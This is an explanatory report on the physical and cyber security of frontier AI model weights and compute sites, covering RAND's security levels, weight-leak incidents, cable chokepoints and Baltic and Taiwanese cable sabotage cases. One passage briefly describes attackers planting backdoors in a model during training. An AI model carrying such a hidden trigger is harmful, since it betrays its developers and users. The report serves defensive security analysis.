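# Physical chokepoints and the security of frontier AI model weights and compute sites

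## What an attacker can steal, corrupt or stop at an AI compute site

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time. A handful of companies train and run them in very large data centers, or compute sites, which fiber-optic cables on land and under the sea connect to each other and to the models' users. An attacker can copy a model, tamper with it during development, or disable the buildings and cables it depends on. These attacks require different tools and do different kinds of damage, and a defense against one may be useless against another or even make it easier.

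Geography matters because many cables and sites rely on the same few places, called chokepoints, such as a strait, a building near a beach or an electrical substation. A single event at a chokepoint, whether a dragging anchor or a missile strike, affects everything that relies on it.

### Weights, training and inference

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

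The weights start as random numbers. During training, chips process a huge amount of text in batches. For each batch, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software measures the error, calculates the small change to each weight that would have reduced it, and applies the changes. A training run repeats this for weeks or months on many thousands of chips. The chips mostly work in step, each handling part of the batch or part of the model, and they must exchange results before the next step can begin. One failed chip or network switch can therefore hold up all the others. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the state of training, so that the run can resume after a failure instead of starting again. How often it should save one depends on how often failures occur.

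Inference means using a finished model to answer requests. The weights no longer change and the requests don't depend on one another, so a company can put copies of the weights at many sites and send each request to any site with spare capacity. This makes inference much harder to stop than a training run, but it also gives a thief more copies to target.

Some arithmetic shows how big these files are. Take an imaginary model with 2 trillion weights, each stored in 2 bytes:

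2 trillion × 2 bytes = 4 terabytes

The full training state is larger. In one common setup the software keeps, for every weight, a 2-byte working copy, a more precise 4-byte copy and two 4-byte running averages of past corrections, which comes to 14 bytes:

2 trillion × 14 bytes = 28 terabytes

This example does not describe any company's actual model, but its order of magnitude is realistic. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research institute RAND, also put the size of frontier models' weights in the terabytes.

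An operator restarting an interrupted run of the illustrative model needs the full 28-terabyte checkpoint, but a thief who only wants to run the model needs just the 4 terabytes of weights. Every checkpoint contains those weights, so a company that keeps spare checkpoints in a second building in case of fire creates another place where someone could steal the model. RAND's list of attack routes includes "Additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data".

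### From a user's question to a chip

Suppose someone in Lisbon sends a question to a model running in Virginia. Their phone encrypts the question and sends it through their internet provider's network to a landing station, the building where a submarine cable comes ashore and joins the land network. The question crosses the Atlantic as pulses of light, comes ashore at a second landing station and continues over long-distance land fiber to the compute site. There it passes through a fiber entrance, the point where outside cables come into the site. Large sites usually have at least two. Servers behind the entrance decrypt the question, check the user's account and send the text to the chips. No single chip has enough memory for the model's 4 terabytes of weights, so the software spreads them over a group of chips, and a very fast internal network carries the intermediate results between them.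 The answer goes back to Lisbon a few tokens at a time.

When a user sends a question to a model overseas, only text crosses the ocean. By RAND's rule of thumb, three words make about four tokens, so a long question of 750 words is about 1,000 tokens, or a few kilobytes. The illustrative model's weights are roughly a billion times larger, and they never travel this path in ordinary use. They leave the building when a company sends a finished model to another site, or when several sites work on one training run over inter-site links, the fiber connections between them.

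The rest of a compute site supports the chips. Storage systems hold the training data and checkpoints. Electricity arrives through a grid connection and transformers, with batteries and usually generators as backup. Pumps and chillers remove heat, and if they stop, the chips have to slow down or shut off, often within minutes. An attacker who wants to halt the work can target whichever of these systems is easiest to reach, and some of them are outdoors. A thief has fewer options, because they have to reach the weights in storage, in the chips' memory or on the network between the two, and then get several terabytes out.

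### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers traditionally divide their work into three goals, and each corresponds to something an attacker can do to a compute site.

Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data. It fails when an intruder copies the weights. The owner still has the original, may not notice the theft for a long time, and cannot get the copy back. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) compare stolen weights with stolen know-how about training. The know-how may be worth more in the long run because it applies to many future models, but it is of little use without chips, data and engineers. Weights give the thief a working model at once. RAND named only two further requirements: the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights, and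 computing power for inference, which in 2024 cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. Many of the developer's restrictions on use are in the weights themselves, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could strip them out and redistribute the model without them.

Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the software without permission. An attacker with access to a training run could plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the attacker triggers it. A proposal for a national AI security program from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives the example of a foreign state planting backdoors for use in a war. The backdoors would not hurt the developer's profits until then, which is one reason the proposal gives for not leaving the problem to the market.

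Availability means that the system works when people need it. It fails when a fire closes a site or a ship cuts a cable. These failures are obvious, and the owner can usually work out how much time was lost and what the repairs cost.

Cutting a cable delays or reroutes traffic, but it leaves the weights where they are stored and does not reveal them. A thief can copy weights without breaking anything, and a competent one would much prefer to. The long public record of severed cables and data center fires is therefore evidence about disruption, not about how well anyone protects weights.

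Protecting the weights can also conflict with keeping the service running. Spare copies and connections help prevent outages, but each must be guarded. Isolation protects the weights but makes faults harder to fix. At RAND's highest level of protection, security takes priority over availability. Staff may not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault in a live service. A later RAND design, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, aims to protect the confidentiality and integrity of weights with strict partitions and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. Its drawbacks include limited connectivity and fixed software.

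### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most discussion of weight theft now uses the vocabulary of RAND's 2024 study, which lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and guessed passwords through bribery, wiretaps and compromised suppliers to armed break-in and military takeover. The study drew on interviews with 32 people, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. It listed a vector only if there was evidence of real use, if several experts testified to such use, or if most of those who commented on it thought it was new but likely.

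The study then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each with all the abilities of the classes below it. The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic defenses. By their scores, eight of the 38 vectors were probably infeasible for the lower three classes but feasible for states, so a company that thinks only about criminals could overlook them.

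Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, corresponds to a class of attacker. A system is at that level if it can probably defeat attackers of that class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Access controls, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights on servers only, guarded data centers |
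| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weight storage; eight independent layers |

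SL5 is much harder to reach than SL4 because it requires withstanding an OC5 operation, which has roughly the capacity of 1,000 specialists working for years on a single target with a budget of up to $1 billion, plus whatever access their state has built up over decades. According to RAND's 2024 report, nobody could yet reach SL5. A draft standard is now an attempt to specify what it would take. IFP's proposal similarly states that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state.

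The experts agreed less about the upper levels than the table suggests. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also argued heatedly about capping the rate at which data can leave. Some considered it an excellent defense that would barely disrupt legitimate work, and others considered it both ineffective and crippling. That dispute depends partly on physical quantities, such as the size of the weights and the speed of a connection, so calculation can settle some of it.

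RAND's study covers theft, copying and mimicry of weights but excludes integrity and availability, so a site could meet every SL5 requirement and still lose its power supply to a single drone. The study's list of attack vectors includes armed break-in, because soldiers can carry off servers, but not bombardment, which wouldn't give an attacker the weights.

### The public record of weight theft

In a 2024 study, RAND counted one known case, "and arguably two", in which a leading model leaked permanently. These were a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both, the developer had given copies to outsiders and somebody passed one on, so neither leak required breaking into a compute site.

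Several incidents in 2026 came closer to the leading companies, but public accounts do not report stolen weights. In April an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was releasing only to selected users, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis of security at AI companies. Using a model gives an attacker much less than holding its weights, because the owner can close the account. In September researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during security testing with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026).

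Also in September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The method was distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Headlines called this stealing, but the weights stay where they are. The questions and answers travel the same route as any other user's, so guards, isolated storage and buried cables don't prevent it.

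None of these accounts describes a break-in that ended with stolen weights, but this offers little reassurance about states. Many of the national security experts whom RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant for criminals and insiders. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But in its own risk report in August, Anthropic had already described sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as out of scope for its current safeguards, and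 added that no frontier developer met the standard of protecting against them. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that one reason for the gap is that isolating systems and restricting employees' access could slow the development of new models.

The lack of public reports is probably better evidence that nobody has stolen weights to publish or sell them than that no intelligence service has stolen them. Someone who publishes or sells weights has to show them to somebody, and the Meta and Mistral files came to light because people shared them online. An intelligence service that wanted to run a rival's model in private would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

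## Where cables and compute sites are concentrated

Cable routes and compute sites are hard to hide. Cable owners publish their routes so that ships and fishing crews can avoid them, and anyone can buy satellite images of a large building site. But the number of cables on a map is a poor guide to how easily someone could cut a place off, because a single event in a strait may disable most of the cables that run through it.

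### Counting events instead of cables

The minimum cut between two points in a network is the smallest number of links that must fail to disconnect them. Suppose five submarine cables come ashore at one landing station, and two land fibers run from there to a compute site. The minimum cut between the site and the far side of the ocean is two, because losing both land fibers isolates the site however many submarine cables land at the station.

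Another version assigns each link the amount of traffic it can carry and finds the cut with the smallest total capacity. A theorem from the 1950s proves that this total equals the most traffic the network can carry between the two points. This figure is often more useful because operators seldom lose every path. More often, they lose so much capacity that the remaining paths become congested.

Both versions treat links as separate, but links often share a trench, a strait or a landing station, where one event could remove them together. Such links form a shared-risk group. For example, seven cables in one trench have a minimum cut of seven, even though one excavator can sever them all. The better measure is therefore the smallest number of events that would disconnect two places.

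Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose seven cables connect a country to the rest of the world, and at any moment each has a 0.05 probability of being out of service. If they fail independently, the probability that all seven are out at once is:

0.05⁷ ≈ 0.00000000078, or about 8 in 10 billion

Now suppose that all seven run through one corridor, and that there is also a 1 percent chance that some event has closed the whole corridor:

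0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05⁷ ≈ 0.01, or 1 in 100

The risk is almost 13 million times larger, and nearly all of it comes from the corridor. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. An eighth cable on the same route would leave the risk at 1 percent. Moving one of the seven to a separate corridor, with its own 1 percent chance of closing, helps far more. That cable would be out about 6 percent of the time, for either reason, so the chance of losing everything falls to:

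0.01 × 0.06 = 0.0006, or 6 in 10,000

The 1 percent is hard to estimate in practice. The industry has plenty of data on single faults, which number about 200 a year worldwide, but very little on events that hit a whole corridor. Such events also tend to damage several cables and leave others intact, so the calculation shows which kind of risk dominates but doesn't predict how often a country will lose connectivity.

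### Hormuz, the Red Sea and Egypt

*Submarine Cable Map 2026* (2026), from the telecom research firm TeleGeography, shows 694 cable systems and 1,893 landings that are active or under construction. Many of the systems pass through a few narrow waterways.

One of these is the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, the only sea route into the Persian Gulf. Because of long-standing problems with Iran, cable owners laid all their cables through the strait close together in Omani waters (Mauldin, *Navigating Hostile Waters*, 2026). The main systems include AAE-1, which connects Southeast Asia to Europe, and FALCON, which connects India and Sri Lanka to the Gulf and Egypt (Reuters, *The Hormuz digital chokepoint*, 2026).

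The strait's importance depends on which places are being connected. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar lie inside the Gulf, but all three have land connections to Saudi Arabia, and Kuwait has another to Iraq. Most of the United Arab Emirates' cables land at Fujairah, on the Gulf of Oman, so they don't pass through the strait. Saudi Arabia gets the vast majority of its international bandwidth from cables on its Red Sea coast. Traffic between Europe and Asia is barely exposed, since the main cables stay at least about 900 miles away. Losing every cable in the strait would therefore not fully disconnect any of these countries, though Mauldin warns that the land networks may not be able to carry all the diverted traffic. He wrote during the fighting of March 2026, which could have damaged the land routes too.

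The Red Sea is a much more serious chokepoint for the world as a whole. Over 90 percent of capacity between Europe and Asia runs through it, Mauldin (2024) estimates in *The Red Sea*. At its southern end, the cables pass through the Bab al-Mandab Strait, which is 16 miles wide at its narrowest. At its northern end, they cross Egypt by land. *The Strategic Future of Subsea Cables*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the crossing. Cables come ashore at one of five Mediterranean landing stations, run through underground ducts beside highways and oil pipelines, and re-enter the water from one of five stations on the other side. The shortest crossing is 124 miles. Builders avoid the Suez Canal because laying or repairing a cable there could halt shipping, and dragging anchors would be a constant danger.

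CSIS counts 14 active cable systems in Egypt, with plans for more than 21 within three years, and attributes about 17 percent of global internet traffic to this route. Elsewhere in the same study, CSIS describes the 17 percent as a share of interregional capacity, which is a smaller total, so the figure is best treated as approximate.

Egypt has worked to separate the cables on land. Telecom Egypt, the state-controlled operator, has ten landing stations and ten crossing routes, and has added new ones in Sinai. This protects against a digger cutting one route or a fire in one station, but not against an event at Bab al-Mandab, where the routes come back together, or a dispute with Telecom Egypt, which every crossing depends on.

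Attempts to bypass Egypt show how hard it is to leave a shared-risk group. Google's Blue-Raman system avoids the country by crossing Israel and Jordan. But its southern half, Raman, still has to run through the Red Sea, and Mauldin lists it among the projects on hold because of the trouble there. The owners of another planned cable, SeaMeWe-6, hoped to avoid the Red Sea by going up the Gulf to Bahrain and then overland across Saudi Arabia. That route would pass through the Strait of Hormuz instead of Bab al-Mandab, and it also appears to be delayed.

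Operators who lose the Red Sea route can still send India's traffic east through Singapore, and East Africa's around the continent and up its west coast. Mauldin compares the drop in capacity to diverting a six-lane highway onto a two-lane road.

### The Pacific ranking

The Pacific has no single strait that all its cables must use, so the danger to them is harder to judge from a map. In September 2026 the China Strategic Risks Institute published an index meant to measure that danger, commissioned by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The index scores trans-Pacific cables on their vulnerability to "gray zone" sabotage, meaning hostile acts short of open war. The factors include water depth, shipping traffic, ownership, distance from China's maritime claims and connections to Taiwan.

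CircleID's *Google and Meta Undersea Cables Rank Among Pacific's Most Vulnerable to Sabotage* lists the Trans-Pacific Express cable as the most vulnerable. E2A, which Verizon partly owns, is second, Google's TPU cable is third and Meta's ORCA is fifth. E2A, TPU and ORCA are still under development, so a break in them would not yet interrupt any traffic. The institute behind the ranking considered Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines particularly exposed because of their location, the contested waters around them and the density of shipping.

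These factors describe how easy a cable would be to reach and how much China might want to damage it. They don't give the probability of an attack. A high score also doesn't mean that many people would lose service, since a vulnerable cable with many good alternatives may matter less than a safer cable without any.

The four high-risk cables that CircleID names all link Taiwan with the United States. Pacific Forum's series of policy briefs, *The Pilot*, lists six systems on that route: E2A, FASTER, ORCA, Trans-Pacific Express, and two that also connect the Philippines, TPU and the Pacific Light Cable Network. The overlap is partly a result of the scoring method, because a connection to Taiwan raises a cable's risk score. Still, a planner who bought capacity on all four cables as backup for Taiwan would be relying on systems that share much of the same risk. Japan has more international routes.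 TeleGeography lists 48 systems there, though many are short links between Japanese islands.

### Landing stations and crowded coasts

Cables that cross an ocean by different routes can still land in the same place. The United States had 30 submarine cables in 2000 and now has 96, with another 34 planned, but TeleGeography warns that a large number "provides no meaningful diversity if they all land at the same few choke points". Transatlantic cables used to concentrate in New York and New Jersey. Newer ones land at Virginia Beach and at Myrtle Beach in South Carolina, and builders plan others in Florida and Maryland. Spreading out the landing sites probably protects the East Coast more than the increase in the total number of cables does.

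Cables are still crowded together off other coasts. A ship sailing from Land's End, the southwestern tip of England, toward Aberystwyth in Wales would cross about 20 of them. Some of the crowding results from regulation. When governments close parts of the seabed to protect wildlife or are slow to approve new landing sites, builders follow existing corridors, where permits can be quicker to get.

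A landing station is more compact than a strait. Ships can damage cables at many points along a corridor, but a fire or power failure at a station affects every cable that depends on its equipment. A fire at one station would not reach another a mile away, but a storm might disable both.

### The largest AI campuses

Compute sites concentrate for different reasons, mainly the supply of electricity and land. The best public data come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power. IT power is the capacity available to the computers, excluding cooling. The table gives Epoch AI's latest estimates of power, in megawatts (MW), and computing capacity, as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, for the five largest campuses by power and several others abroad.

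| Campus | Location | IT power | Computing capacity (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Memphis, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | Ohio | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Georgia | 636 MW | 769,000 |
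| DayOne Nusajaya | Johor, Malaysia | 473 MW | 584,000 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Inner Mongolia, China | 221 MW | 123,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | Inner Mongolia, China | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Hebei, China | 169 MW | 32,000 |
| Stargate UAE | Abu Dhabi | 0 MW in November 2026 | 0 |

The five largest American campuses have about 28 percent of the power at all 99 sites in the dataset. Their share of the world's total is smaller, because the dataset covers only an estimated 46 percent of global AI computing capacity (plausible range 30 to 79 percent).

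The order of the two largest data centers is uncertain. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. Epoch usually infers power from satellite photographs. It counts the cooling units and fans outside a building and estimates how much heat they can remove. The estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time, but the two sites differ by less than that. In one check, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the estimate for a Google building in Omaha almost exactly matched a permit. In another case, Epoch misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 GW.

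Compute is becoming more concentrated at single sites. The power of the largest data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The five largest planned campuses are all in the United States. Epoch AI expects the largest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, to reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

The Gulf's importance is still mostly in the future. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) estimated that the Abu Dhabi campus would have 200 MW running by December 2026 and 1,000 MW in early 2028. Those estimates rely on satellite images taken in November 2025, before the war, and deserve little weight until someone confirms them.

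China's campuses are much smaller, but some are growing quickly. The Ulanqab site could reach 700 MW in 2027, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) tentatively assigns its chips to ByteDance. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Huawei's Horinger site will reach 351 MW by early 2028. Both sites are far inland, as is Alibaba's Zhangbei site. The government's program for moving computing westward favors Zhangbei's county for its wind and solar power, according to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026).

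### Neighbors and Northern Virginia

A list of campuses, like a list of cables, can hide shared points of failure. Epoch counts buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 km, and share an owner or operator. Buildings on opposite sides of a road therefore count as two sites if they have different owners and operators, even though one substation failure could affect both.

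Several of the largest sites are near other companies' data centers. Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft data centers while studying Meta's Prometheus in the New Albany business park in Ohio, and Google has a cluster in the same area. Near Abilene, Texas, Microsoft and the developer Crusoe plan a 900 MW site next to OpenAI's, and another company is building a 2 GW Stargate campus just across the county line, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. If all of these are finished, the Abilene area will have over 3.7 GW, nearly a quarter of the power at all the sites Epoch AI now tracks. How many of these campuses would fail together depends on which substations, gas pipelines and fiber routes they share, and that can't be determined from power capacity alone.

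Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers, around Ashburn in Loudoun County, outside Washington. The cluster grew around an early internet exchange, and Amazon opened its first cloud region there in 2006. Epoch AI lists seven sites in Virginia and 15 in Texas, partly because its dataset mainly covers large AI facilities that opened in 2024 or later and omits most of the older cloud buildings. A ranking of training campuses therefore understates how much depends on Northern Virginia. A model trained in Texas may still need services in Northern Virginia to check a customer's account or retrieve a file.

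### How much frontier training depends on submarine cables

A training run inside one inland campus hardly depends on submarine cables. The chips exchange their results over the building's internal network, and the operator can load the training data before starting. A run in Abilene, for example, could continue even if every cable in the Atlantic failed.

Training runs that span several campuses depend on outside fiber, but so far mainly on land. Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros reported in *Multi-Datacenter Training* (2024) that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already carrying out plans to train across several campuses. Google had three sites about 15 miles apart around Omaha and Council Bluffs, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln.

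Distance slows training because the chips have to wait for one another. Light travels through fiber at about 208,000 km per second, so a signal needs roughly a quarter of a millisecond to cover 15 miles and return. A round trip between the US coasts takes 43 milliseconds, a delay that Patel and colleagues considered hard to overcome for standard training, and one between Virginia and London would take nearly 60. Methods that exchange results less often can tolerate longer delays, so an intercontinental run is physically possible, but companies have little reason to attempt one while they can find enough power on a single continent.

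Inference depends on submarine cables much more than training does when the user and the model are on different continents. Carriers expect this dependence to decline gradually. GLF's *Implications of a local internet*, a paper for international telecom carriers, describes large-scale training as staying in a few places while inference moves closer to users. A copy of the model in Frankfurt could keep serving European customers during an Atlantic cable outage if the login and billing systems were also in Europe.

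The initial transfer of weights abroad also requires a cable, but it can usually wait or take another route. Backup checkpoints can too, although waiting puts recent work at risk. If the second copy is kept on another continent and the connection fails for a week, a fire at the main site during that week would destroy the newest work. A training run may also continue without engineers who are overseas until something breaks, and then the delay depends on whether anyone closer can fix it.

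Foreign campuses are the clearest exception to the rule that training does not depend on undersea cables. An American company training a model in Abu Dhabi would need international connections to send its data and software there, supervise the run from home and bring back the trained model. Most of the Emirates' cables avoid the Strait of Hormuz, but the shortest route from there to Europe goes through the Red Sea. The Johor campus in Malaysia, which Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) puts at 473 MW, is close to Singapore, where TeleGeography lists 44 cable systems. Johor therefore has many more possible routes than Abu Dhabi, though its traffic must first cross a narrow strait to reach Singapore's landing stations.

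How much AI will increase submarine cable traffic also depends on where training and inference happen. TeleGeography's *Escaping the Matrix* gives no definitive forecast, because they may happen in the same city or on opposite sides of the world. The companies involved are investing on the assumption that they will need the capacity. TeleGeography estimates that a handful of content providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, already use 74 percent of the world's international bandwidth. Its *Connecting the AI Revolution* forecasts a ninefold increase in such companies' international bandwidth between 2025 and 2035. That bandwidth also carries video, search and ordinary cloud traffic, so the forecast is of little use for estimating AI traffic alone.

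## Cable cuts by accident and by sabotage

Submarine cables suffer about 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide. Dawn's *Hormuz digital chokepoint* (2026) attributes 70 to 80 percent of them to accidental human activity, mainly fishing and ships' anchors. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, counts only about 1 percent as intentional, according to an analysis by the law firm Steptoe. Currents, earthquakes, undersea volcanoes, typhoons and equipment failures account for most of the rest.

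The yearly total barely changed between 2014 and 2025, although the combined length of the world's cables grew considerably, so a mile of cable now fails less often on average. The 1 percent is the least certain of these figures, because it can include only cases where somebody established intent, and a crew that cuts a cable on purpose has good reason to call it an accident. But even if the true share were five times higher, accidents would still outnumber attacks by more than ten to one.

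### Britain's cuts in 1914

On August 5, 1914, hours after Britain entered the First World War, the British cable ship *Alert* pulled up and cut five German cables in the English Channel. It was clear who had cut them and why. The cables had linked Germany to France, Spain, Tenerife and, via the Azores, New York. Germany lost its direct telegraph connection to the Americas for the rest of the war.

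Germany switched to radio and to cables belonging to neutral countries, some of which passed through Britain. In January 1917 British codebreakers intercepted the Zimmermann telegram on one of those cables. In it, Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States, and its publication helped bring the Americans into the war. Cutting Germany's cables had pushed its later messages onto lines where Britain could read them. An operator who reroutes traffic after a cut today faces a milder version of the same problem, and needs to encrypt the backup route as well as the main one.

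### Four ships in the Baltic

At least 11 cables in the Baltic Sea were damaged between October 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Windward, a maritime analytics firm cited in MarineLink's *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026). That is about five a year, or roughly 3 percent of the world's cable faults, which alone would not be very suspicious in a shallow sea full of ships. Governments were alarmed because a few ships did most of the damage, each by dragging an anchor a very long way.

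| Ship | Flag | Date | What it damaged | Distance dragged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Newnew Polar Bear* | Hong Kong | October 2023 | A gas pipeline and telecom cables | More than 50 miles |
| *Yi Peng 3* | China | November 2024 | Two telecom cables | More than 100 miles |
| *Eagle S* | Cook Islands | December 2024 | A power cable and four telecom cables | About 56 miles |
| *Fitburg* | Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | December 2025 | Two telecom cables | About 81 miles |

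The container ship *Newnew Polar Bear* was starting its return voyage to China when the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia failed, along with telecom cables. Finnish investigators followed a trail along the seabed and recovered the ship's anchor. China eventually acknowledged that the ship had caused the damage and prosecuted the captain in Hong Kong, where he said it was an accident. On November 18, 2026, the prosecution dropped the criminal damage charge because it could not locate key witnesses (Mok, 2026, *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages*), so no court tested his account. The captain was fined about $500 for breaking navigation rules, and the shipping company paid about $200. The reported damage was over $50 million, and the pipeline stayed closed for about six and a half months.

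The *Yi Peng 3*, a bulk carrier that had left a Russian port, cut a cable between Lithuania and Sweden and then one between Finland and Germany. The first cable carried about a third of Lithuania's internet capacity, but operators rerouted the traffic and few users noticed. Repair crews had both cables working again by the end of the month. The ship waited between Denmark and Sweden for about a month before China let officials from the affected countries board as observers. Sweden's accident investigators reported in April 2025 that they could not determine whether the crew had lowered the anchor deliberately or failed to secure it.

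On Christmas Day 2024, the oil tanker *Eagle S* cut Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia, and then four telecom cables. The ship was part of Russia's "shadow fleet", a group of up to 1,000 aging ships with opaque ownership that carry Russian oil despite sanctions. Most of the telecom repairs took a couple of weeks, but Estlink 2 was out of service for about six months. The cable's owners want about €105 million from three of the ship's officers, including €55.3 million for repairs, with most of the rest for lost income, as Martin (2026) reports in *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*. The officers blamed the ship's loss of speed on engine trouble and pointed to the bad weather, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court*.

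Of the four cases, only that of the *Fitburg*, a cargo ship sailing from St. Petersburg to Israel, led to criminal convictions. The ship dragged a chain and the shank of an anchor across nine telecom and power cables and a gas pipeline, but damaged only two telecom cables (Perälä, 2026, *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista*). It may have done so little damage because the shank, the anchor's shaft, was dragging without the flukes that dig into the seabed. Elisa, which owned one of the cables, kept its services running over other routes.

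On November 5, 2026, the Helsinki District Court sentenced the Russian captain to three and a half years in prison and the Azerbaijani boatswain to two years and ten months, and ordered them to pay about €1.9 million. The court ruled that both had acted intentionally, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable Sabotage* (2026). Finland had released the ship after about two weeks but kept the two men in the country, according to The Insider's *Finnish court sentences captain and boatswain of ship that damaged underwater cables* (2026). The captain plans to appeal.

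CircleID's *Finnish Court Jails Two Ship Crew Members for Baltic Sea Cable Damage* gives the court's reasons. The anchor was properly secured when the ship left St. Petersburg, and its locking mechanism worked. The judges concluded that the anchor went down in Russian territorial waters, that both men must have known it was dragging, and that the ship sailed on for about two hours after the Finnish authorities first made contact.

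Finnish criminal law treats a result as intentional if the person aimed at it or considered it certain or quite probable. A sailor who knows that an anchor is dragging toward charted cables and keeps going can therefore be guilty without wanting to cut anything. gCaptain translates the name of the crime, *törkeä tuhotyö*, as "aggravated sabotage", while CircleID translates it as "aggravated criminal damage". The crime does not require a foreign government to be involved.

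### Taiwan

Taiwan says outside forces damaged its cables 36 times between 2019 and 2023, according to Steptoe. The worst case for the public was in February 2023, when two Chinese ships cut both cables to the Matsu Islands six days apart. About 13,000 people live on the islands, a Taiwanese archipelago near the Chinese coast. For about 50 days they relied on a backup microwave link with a small fraction of the cables' capacity. Taiwan's authorities did not claim to have proof that either ship acted on purpose.

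Two cuts near the main island in early 2025 had much less effect. Chunghwa Telecom moved the traffic to other cables both times. In January a freighter, the *Shunxing 39*, apparently damaged the Trans-Pacific Express, which the China Strategic Risks Institute later ranked first among vulnerable Pacific cables. Rough weather kept Taiwan's coast guard from boarding the freighter, which continued to South Korea. In February the *Hong Tai 58*, a Togolese-flagged ship with a Chinese crew, cut a cable between Taiwan and the Penghu Islands, and the coast guard detained it.

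In June 2025 a court in Tainan sentenced the captain of the *Hong Tai 58* to three years in prison for deliberately damaging the cable, Taiwan's first conviction of this kind. The captain admitted some negligence but denied intent, and prosecutors did not establish that the Chinese government had ordered the damage.

Whether the coast guard reaches a ship in time can matter more than how strongly the ship is suspected. Taiwan tried the captain of the *Hong Tai 58* because its coast guard caught the ship nearby, but it could not question the crew of the *Shunxing 39* because that ship got away.

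### The Red Sea

In February 2024 Houthi forces in Yemen hit the cargo ship *Rubymar* with a missile. The crew dropped the anchor before abandoning ship, and the damaged ship drifted and dragged it over several cables. Steptoe estimates that the cuts affected a quarter of the data traffic between Asia and Europe. No country lost its connection completely, but some repairs took until the summer, partly because of the fighting and difficulty getting permits. The missile attack was deliberate but the cable damage was probably a side effect, so it is hard to classify in statistics that divide cuts into accidents and attacks.

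On September 6, 2025, several more cables failed near Jeddah in Saudi Arabia, among them SeaMeWe-4 and IMEWE, which connect South Asia to Europe. Internet users in Pakistan, India and the United Arab Emirates reported slow connections. Microsoft warned customers of Azure, its cloud service, to expect longer delays on traffic that normally passed through the Middle East. The company rerouted the data, and Azure stayed online. The International Cable Protection Committee thought a commercial ship had probably dragged its anchor over the cables.

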